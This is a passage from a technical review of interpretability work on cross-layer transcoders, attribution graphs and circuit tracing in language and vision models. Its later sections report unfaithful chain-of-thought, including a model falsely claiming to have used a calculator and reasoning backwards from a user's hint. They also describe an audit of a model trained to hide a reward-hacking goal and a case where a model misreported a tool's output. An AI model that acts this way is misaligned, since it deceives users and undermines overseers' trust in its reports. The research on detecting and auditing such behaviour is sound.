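The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, the joined length is 1. If it writes such a vector to four layers, the joined length is only $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. The penalty also uses a tanh function, which levels off, so the extra decoder vectors add even less to it. A TopK CLT has no such penalty, so it doesn't penalize them at all. Training can therefore reduce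 the number of active features by using early ones to reproduce what later layers compute.

However, this can't be the whole explanation for the hand-built network. Each of its five neurons is active on a quarter of the inputs, so a CLT that copied them would average 1.25 active features, compared with about two for the lookup table. Training didn't produce this faithful solution even though it was sparser.

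### Objections to the example

When the researchers published the example, one critic asked for inputs on which the CLT gives a different output from the network, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. On this view, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should generalise, but replied that two different circuits can give the same output on every input. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product.

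The four-feature table above supports their reply. Its sum equals the network's output for *all* inputs between −1 and 1, not only the original 16. The two differ only outside that range, such as at $a = 3$, $b = -3$ and $c = d = 1$, where the network's output is 4 and the table's is 6. So testing new inputs can miss a skipped step that an ablation would reveal. The trained CLT used JumpReLUs, so it might differ from the network at smaller inputs.

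Another critic argued that a single layer can compute this function, and asked whether it matters that the CLT found a different circuit. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and that this network used two steps. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. The lookup table is enough to predict the output, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the network used the intermediate concept "a and b differ".

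### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The same researchers looked for this behaviour in GPT-2 by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders under matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from GPT-2's activations.

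They also drew graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, using transcoders that others had trained. With per-layer transcoders, features from all layers contributed about equally to the most likely token. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers. Neither result proves that the CLTs skipped steps. If a concept stays in the residual stream across many layers, a CLT is supposed to represent it with one early feature, so early features should contribute more even in a faithful CLT.

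A more specific case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders has one group of features for forms of the word "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The second group isn't specific to the licence, since it was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering this group with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and steering also produced "-ing" forms in a made-up licence.

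The researchers found no counterpart to this group in the CLT's graph, where the features for "sell" mostly connect directly to features in the first two layers. In the per-layer graph, the model appears to combine general grammar with a few memorised details, whereas in the CLT's graph it appears to use a memorised lookup. The steering results are good evidence that the verb features affect the output, and therefore that the CLT missed something. But they don't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could be relying on memorisation, as the CLT's graph suggests. A commenter thought the case might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, since they expect the penalty to cause such omissions regularly, but they had not yet finished further case studies.

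Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible problem with CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this evidence preliminary, and a feature could be real without matching a neuron.

One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that the penalty for writing to four layers with vectors of length 1 is 4 instead of 2. Someone who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, which suggests that the joined length is not the main cause. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as the next five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip a step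 within its range.

### What cross-layer features gain

The property that makes CLT graphs readable has a downside, which is that it also allows shortcuts. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT gave shorter paths than per-layer transcoders, partly because it merged a chain of near-identical features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, one reason such chains exist is that in many models the residual stream's vectors grow longer from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks everything written earlier. The model has to write a concept repeatedly to keep it detectable. Merging these repetitions loses little, and it avoids a problem with per-layer transcoders, where one missing feature breaks the chain and prevents researchers from tracing it further back.

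Researchers can tell harmless repetition from a skipped step by cutting the connection between two layers in the original model. If both layers only contribute to the same concept, the behaviour should survive. If the second layer transforms what the first one computed, the behaviour should fail, as it does in the hand-built network. This test is much harder in a language model, where concepts don't have separate directions that researchers know in advance.

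Another check is to trace a circuit that is already partly known. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that raise the logits for later years and lower those for earlier ones, with the boundary depending on the year in the prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a CLT would find the same mechanism. The CLT had about 590,000 features, of which 79 were active on an average token, and its replacement model reached 59 percent token accuracy.

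Using the graph for the 1711 sentence, Goodfire, an interpretability company, selected the features with the strongest effects on the likely answers. It then measured how each feature affected every possible answer when the starting year changed. Several of the features were clearly relevant, but they looked less tidy than the neurons:

| Feature | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 425104 | promotes years above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year |
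| 461858 | promotes years from about 10 to 30, but only for starting years from 6 to 14 |
| 349410 | promotes years around 11, but only for the starting year 11 |
| 402486 | promotes low years and suppresses high ones, for starting years below 27 |

Feature 425104 promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790, and feature 402486 works against the correct answer. Features 461858 and 349410 look like entries in a lookup table, as one would expect if the CLT had replaced a general comparison with special cases. But Goodfire chose all the features using a single prompt with the year 11, which favours features specific to that year. Goodfire suggests that averaging over prompts might give a cleaner circuit. It also didn't ablate any features. The study therefore shows that a CLT can find relevant parts of a known mechanism with little manual work, but not that GPT-2 uses those parts in the way the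 graph depicts.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed the XOR of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran each subgraph of it on its own as a candidate circuit, and found 85 that gave the correct answer on all the test data. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these subgraphs as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 interpretations were consistent with a subgraph's activations, which gave more than 45,000 possible explanations of how the network computes XOR.

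Interventions didn't identify a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that might hold the algorithms' intermediate results. They tested each candidate group of neurons by replacing its activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to match them to the network.

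As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. This might help in language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody has shown that it does. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

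Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem. Once the transcoders are fixed, a formula determines the edges, so researchers don't have to choose among thousands of subgraphs. But the transcoders depend on the random seed, as SAEs do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in the other run. About 9,800 of 32,000 features had a match, but only about 22,000 of a million did, and those 22,000 accounted for less than 14 percent of all feature activations. Two researchers who train transcoders with different seeds could therefore get graphs with mostly different nodes for the same prompt.

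Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations need not matter if the goal is to predict or control a model, since they may all work equally well. But it does matter if the goal is to identify which concepts the model used. If one circuit for the label "harbour" includes water and another, equally successful one doesn't, researchers need an intervention whose predicted effect differs between the two circuits.

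## Circuits in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust a group to fit a result.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published circuits come from these successes and capture only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. They are evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they don't show how common those mechanisms are. When a graph gives useful insight, an experienced reader can find its key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two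 hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

### Recalling a state capital in two steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first work out that Dallas is in Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned that "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur together, in which case it doesn't need to represent Texas at all. Both methods give the same answer.

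The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut:

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" → output
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin" → output
- "Dallas" → "say Austin" → output

If this circuit is right, "Texas" should depend on "Dallas" but not on "capital". Lindsey and colleagues tested this with negative steering. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

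In a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate concept. When the prompt has "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", its graph has a "California" group in place of the "Texas" group. The researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce this result, so the later part of the circuit seems to look up the capital of whichever state the intermediate features represent.

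The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes to the normal answer, because the researchers could activate "California" strongly enough to override the shortcut. Swaps that inserted a place other than a US state also needed stronger activations. But the chain doesn't seem unique to Claude, since Birardi and Paulo's swaps in Gemma-2-2B and Arora and colleagues' "Dallas Texas" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B suggest a similar chain.

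A similar chain appears in a medical example. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances. In the graph, features for pregnancy and high blood pressure activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention. These activate features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. A weaker group of features represents disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

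Other medical graphs were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But the features for coronary disease received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

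The last word of a rhyming line has to fit both the sound and the sense. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would then have combined at the last word.

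The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break before the second line. Features on the final "it" of the first line activate features for words with a similar ending. These activate features at the line break for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then make the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit".

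To check whether the line break matters, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. They did this at one token at a time, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used a different transition that suited a line ending in "habit". If the model were improvising, suppressing these features would not be expected to change the middle of the line.

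Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, the model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In one published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about a "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

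The interventions show that the model uses information about the coming rhyme to build the line, whereas a probe could have shown only that the rhyme is decodable at the line break. Because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", the 70 percent measures how strongly an injected word controls the line, not how often the model plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked the right features, or the model may have written the line without planning the rhyme.

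### Adding two numbers along two paths

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The graph has two main parallel paths. One computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The other path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Neither result determines the answer alone, but 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

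The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, and the model needs such a step because of how neurons and features combine their inputs. Suppose attention has copied the last digits of both numbers, $m$ and $n$, to the "=" token. The score of a feature there is a sum of separate contributions:

$$h(m, n) = u(m) + v(n) + b$$

A general feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But the formula implies that

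$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same terms. If both scores on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. With a ReLU, the feature would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, which are 4 and 6. No single feature can recognise all the pairs with a given sum in one step.

A feature for a single pair avoids the problem. If a 6 in the first number and a 9 in the second each contribute 1, all other digits contribute 0, and $b = -1$, the score is positive only when both digits are present. A later feature can then represent "the sum ends in 5" by adding the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8, 1 + 4 and so on. The constraint also applies to the original model's neurons, so the lookup step isn't merely a product of the CLT.

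Intervention experiments at Anthropic mostly supported the claim that the model uses two paths. Suppressing the group of features for a number ending in 6 weakened every later step of the last-digit path but left "the sum is near 92" mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of 36 and 59 weakened the size path but had little effect on the last-digit path. The two paths therefore seem to be largely separate.

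The experiments are good evidence for two paths but poor evidence about what the model computes when a digit is missing. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the answer 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would not explain the answer 91, which came from suppressing the group for a number ending in 9, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Suppressing the "6 + 9" feature itself spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, which fits a model that still represents the approximate size of the sum.

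The "6 + 9" feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, it helps the model predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature is active where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and should end at minute 45. How the model detects that such texts require addition remains unexplained.

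A sum can also be an intermediate result. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards the output 9, but together with features for the type of expression, they also activate a path that uses 9 as a step towards 27. The effect of one concept can therefore depend on which others are active.

When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, the method people learn at school. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data and developed its own way of adding separately.

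### Suppressing a default refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about such a person, and a guess is the natural way to continue the sentence. But when a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him, because its later training as an assistant discouraged guessing in such cases.

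In the graph, this refusal appears to be the default. Features that are active in nearly any chat between a user and an assistant activate "can't answer" features, which promote the apology. "Unknown name" features add to the effect, and they too seem to be active by default when a name appears. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but they are too weak to override the refusal.

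When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball". The Jordan features also have to supply the answer, since suppressing the refusal doesn't determine which sport the model names.

This predicts that activating the "known answer" features for an unknown name should make the model invent an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues did this with the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", which suggest doubt.

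Some results didn't fit the circuit. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit can also explain an answer that the model invented without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study of this circuit, the model answered that it couldn't name a paper.

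Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Strongly suppressing these features in the Karpathy prompt strengthened "can't answer" and eventually led to a refusal. The model therefore seems to have responded to a familiar name as if it had the answer. Because the suppression had to be strong, it is unclear how much these features contributed to the mistake.

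### Checking written reasoning against the circuit

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. As the addition example suggests, these steps may differ from the computation that produces the answer. Here, "unfaithful" describes the written reasoning rather than the circuit.

In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed a calculation based on the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly, and it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the researchers couldn't rule out one that their method had missed.

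In the third case, the model again needed this cosine and had to multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it took the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 from the next step of the problem, and worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8.

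Researchers can also test the graph without changing any features. If the model works backwards from the hint, a different hint should change its reasoning. Changing the hint did change the reasoning, and the written steps always ended at the answer the user had suggested. In the square root problem, by contrast, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever the hint. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find in these prompts, which made unfaithful reasoning much easier to find than it would be in ordinary conversations.

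Reading graphs by hand is too slow for large numbers of answers, so later projects train classifiers on the graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) introduces CRV, which draws a graph for each reasoning step by following the strongest connections back from the output. CRV summarises each graph in statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected, and a classifier uses these to assess the reasoning. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a neural network to the graphs of models that answer from retrieved documents. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs, while unfaithful answers tend to have more fragmented ones.

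Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, designed a detector called CIE-Scorer for reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. It works in four steps:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few informative tokens. These are tokens about which the model was uncertain, and whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence or the model's next predictions.
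2. It draws a small attribution graph from the selected tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into one vector, the sentence's "internal" representation.
3. It averages the model's activations at layer 15 over the sentence and transforms the result into a vector of the same size, the "external" representation.
4. It links the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each kind of vector. In both, every sentence is connected to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors.

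The score $s$ is the distance between the two larger graphs:

$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,(A^{\text{ext}}_{ij} - A^{\text{int}}_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|x^{\text{ext}}_i - x^{\text{int}}_k\|^2\right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of sentence $i$, $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from sentence $i$ to sentence $j$, and $\pi$ describes how the sentences of one graph match those of the other. The distance is small if some matching makes both the vectors and the links agree. CIE-Scorer labels the reasoning unfaithful if the score exceeds a threshold.

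Shen and colleagues tested it on a collection of reasoning traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The problems covered logic (LogicQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). They compared CIE-Scorer with 11 other methods. Five of these alter something, such as the written steps or the order of the answer options, and check whether the answer changes. Another asks a language model to judge the reasoning by a list of criteria. The table shows accuracy in percent:

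| Problems | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language-model judge | Best alteration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0 | out of memory | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| AQuA | 77.0 | 63.0 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 | out of memory | 70.2 | 46.4 |

CIE-Scorer was the most accurate on all four sets. Its lead was smaller on the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged traces that are truly unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the detector finds. It beat the best competitor on F1 by 1.4 to 4.2 points. Tracing only selected tokens also cut peak memory use by about half compared with CRV, which traces every token and ran out of memory on two of the sets.

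The attribution graphs seem to carry useful information. Average accuracy fell from 75.5 to 65.5 percent without the neural network that encodes the graphs, and fell by the same amount when the detector selected tokens by the model's uncertainty alone. Detectors trained on one kind of problem sometimes worked well on another, but those transferred to or from algebra usually had less than half the F1 score of a detector trained on the target problems.

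These results don't show that CIE-Scorer can observe whether a model's reasoning is faithful. The people who labelled the traces looked for visible signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer already chosen, and didn't examine the model's internal computation. Training then adjusts the vectors so that the distance is small for traces labelled faithful and large for the others:

$$L = (1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\ m - s)$$

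where $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful trace and 0 for a faithful one, and $m$ is the smallest distance that training aims for on unfaithful traces. A large distance therefore means that the trace resembles those that people called unfaithful. It isn't a direct measurement of disagreement between the text and the circuit, and even the "external" vectors come from the model's own activations. The comparison also favours CIE-Scorer somewhat, because it learned from labelled examples while the language-model judge and the alteration tests did not. Shen and colleagues didn't intervene on any features, so their work shows that graphs can help to predict human judgements, but not that the traced concepts caused the answers.

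### Circuit tracing in model audits

An audit examines whether a model has goals or habits that its developers don't want. Lindsey and colleagues tried circuit tracing on a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model's training data included a fictional study of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so it kept its goal secret when asked.

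The researchers trained a CLT with 10 million features and found that one of them represents the flaws described in the fictional study. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format, and the feature was active on all of them, whatever the subject. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. The concept therefore seems to have become part of how the model represents its role as an assistant.

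In graphs for the unwanted behaviour, this feature and several related ones combined with features for the subject of the conversation. For example, when the user asked about law schools, they joined features for law and promoted phrases that change the subject, such as "by the way". Suppressing the group made the behaviour much rarer:

| Behaviour | Normal | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
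| Mentions calling 911 after listing law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the user to vote after listing law schools | 56% | 0% |

The model also answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for a soup, but this habit came mostly from a different circuit. The hidden-goal features contributed only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, promoted "chocolate" more strongly, probably because training had rewarded this habit directly. Even so, negative steering of the hidden-goal features changed the answer to "vegetables".

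The researchers knew the goal before they looked for it, but a real auditor wouldn't. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a real audit. An audit with these graphs that found no problem would therefore be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic has since used the method on a model it was about to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes cases in which the model misreported a software tool's output. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the auditors investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

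Anthropic built an attribution graph with features from a weakly causal crosscoder, a relative of the CLT, and found two competing paths. One led back to the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. The other, stronger path led back to the user's question, where the model had already worked out the answer and an "ends in 91" feature was active. Anthropic concludes that the model reported 491 because it relied on its earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

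This doesn't fully clear the model, because features for deception and false information were active *after* it had written 491. The auditors checked this with an activation oracle, a version of Claude they had trained to describe activations in words. On the token after "491", it described an assistant about to give a deceptive answer. They also let the model write the user's next message, and it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?". These results suggest that the model represented its report as false after writing it.

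The graph is evidence about why the model gave the wrong report, while the oracle and the later features show only what the model represented after giving it. Anthropic doesn't report intervening on either path. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the user's question, which should make the model report 492 if the explanation is right.

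## Circuits in image models

Most of the language-model circuits described so far come from short prompts. A vision transformer receives 196 patches from a small photograph, and the image generator FLUX.1 works with 1,024 image positions for a 512-by-512-pixel picture. A water feature may be active at fifty of these positions. A graph with a separate node for each feature at each position would contain fifty copies of "water", and each copy could have an edge to every copy of "harbour".

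Researchers usually merge the copies of a feature that appear at different positions in the image. This makes the graph readable, but the graph no longer shows which part of the image affected which other part, and positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel out.

### Seeing what an image feature responds to

People can often label a language feature by reading the words that activate it, but for an image feature they can only look at regions of pictures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which traces circuits in three vision transformers, reports that features in early layers are hard to interpret from whole pictures because a feature may respond to a single patch. Marking that patch made the features much easier to interpret. Some features, such as those for vanishing points or the space between two objects, are still hard to put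 into words.

Images also provide fewer useful examples for the same amount of computation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, point out that a paragraph of text can provide hundreds of informative examples, one per token. Their model turns each picture into 256 tokens, but most pictures are so uniform that all 256 may provide no more information about the features than a single word.

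Automatic labels are less reliable for the same reasons. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) studied 5,000 features of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures. An earlier method used a larger model to label each feature from the five pictures on which it was most active, with the inactive patches blacked out. Lanza and colleagues used CLIP to compare each feature's pictures with all the suggested labels. Only 15 percent of the labels were the best match for their own pictures. When the larger model was also given the question and answer that went with each picture, the figure rose to 45 percent. But this version produced far fewer visual labels, so each was compared with fewer alternatives, which may explain part of the gain.

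It is also hard to decide what to explain in an image model. Researchers studying a language model can start from a defined task, such as naming a state's capital, but an image model may give two photographs of boats the same label for different reasons. An average over the circuits for many boat pictures might therefore not describe how the model handles any one of them.

### The residual replacement model

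The residual replacement model, published in September 2025, simplifies the problem by tracing only how features in the residual stream change from one layer to the next. The researchers applied it to a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs (ViT), to DINOv2 and to CLIP. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They kept SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

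Each feature has one node per layer, and the node's activation is the feature's average over all patches. If water is active at strength 4 on 49 of the 196 patches, its node has an activation of 1. The importance of an edge from a feature $u$ to a feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\; \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\; (u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the label's logit minus the average logit of all labels, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. Suppose the water node has an activation of 1 and a median activation of 0. If one unit of water activation raises the harbour feature by 0.5, and one unit of the harbour feature raises the label's score by 2, the edge between them has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.

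An edge in an attribution graph measures a feature's contribution to the next feature, whereas an edge here estimates the feature's effect on the label through the next feature. It is only an estimate because attention and thousands of neurons lie between the two layers. With the patches merged, the calculation takes a few seconds per picture. Calculating each feature separately at each patch would take about 200 times as long.

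To find a circuit, the researchers start at the last layer and choose the $k$ features with the largest effect on the label. In the layer before, they choose the $k$ features with the most important edges to those already in the circuit, and they repeat this step back to the first layer. Earlier methods ranked a feature by its total effect through all features in later layers. A feature for grass could then enter the circuit because of its effect on features that the circuit leaves out.

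The last modification concerns the gradients in the formula. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and in vision transformers it tends to be noisy, partly because of attention and normalisation. The researchers extended LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales some of the backward gradient paths through these parts. Freezing attention and normalisation in the local replacement model serves a similar purpose.

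### Human ratings of features and neurons

The researchers examined 200 features per layer in all three models, about 6,600 in total. They sorted the features into categories such as line, colour, texture, object and position, and checked one another's interpretations. In early layers, most features respond to simple patterns within a patch. One feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lies inside one patch. By layer 5, one feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

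They also compared how interpretable features and neurons are. For each layer, they drew 640 examples at random from both groups and rated each one as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. Sixteen students with no background in interpretability did the same. The researchers and the students both rated features higher than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally lower in the middle layers, where concepts are more abstract.

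These ratings measure whether people see a pattern in a feature's examples. People can see a pattern and still mislabel the feature, as happened with the "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How well the circuits reproduce a label's score

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, the researchers keep its features and set all others to their median activations. They compare the label's score $m$ in this state with its score in the full model and its score when every feature is at its median:

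$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

If the score is 10 with the full model, 2 with an empty circuit and 8 with the circuit being tested, that circuit's faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75 percent. Faithfulness depends on how many features the circuit contains, so the researchers measure it for circuits of different sizes and report the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly an average. They cap each value at 100 percent because a circuit without inhibiting features can score higher than the full model.

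The table shows the results in percent for 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Units | How the circuit was built | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | random choice | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features | earlier selection method | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features | edge-based selection | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features | edge-based selection, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
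| Neurons | edge-based selection, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Correcting the gradients helped more than changing the selection, especially in CLIP. Feature circuits were also much more faithful than neuron circuits. However, the "neurons" here appear to be residual stream coordinates, which have no special status. MLP neurons would be a stronger baseline.

The score of 94.1 percent is an average over many circuit sizes, while the published diagrams show only three features per layer, so it doesn't mean that a small diagram explains 94.1 percent of a decision. A second measure, the share of the score that disappears without the circuit's features, was above 99 percent in all three models. But random circuits also reached between 78 and 90 percent, so a high value means little.

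Neither measure shows whether the circuit's features affect one another as proposed, so the researchers removed its features at one layer and measured how much the activations of its later features fell. The average fall was 54.5 percent in ViT, 54.8 percent in DINOv2 and 53.8 percent in CLIP, compared with 31 to 36 percent for random circuits. The later features therefore kept almost half their activity, which presumably came from features outside the circuit or from the part of the residual stream that the SAEs don't capture.

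The two kinds of score can also rank circuits differently. The researchers reimplemented a method by Rajaram and colleagues, designed for older image networks, that selects features by their effects on one another without considering the label. Its causal scores were as high or slightly higher, at 55 to 57 percent, but its faithfulness was only 56.3 percent in ViT and 36.7 percent in CLIP. A circuit can contain strongly connected features that contribute little to the answer.

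### A green apple and a freight car

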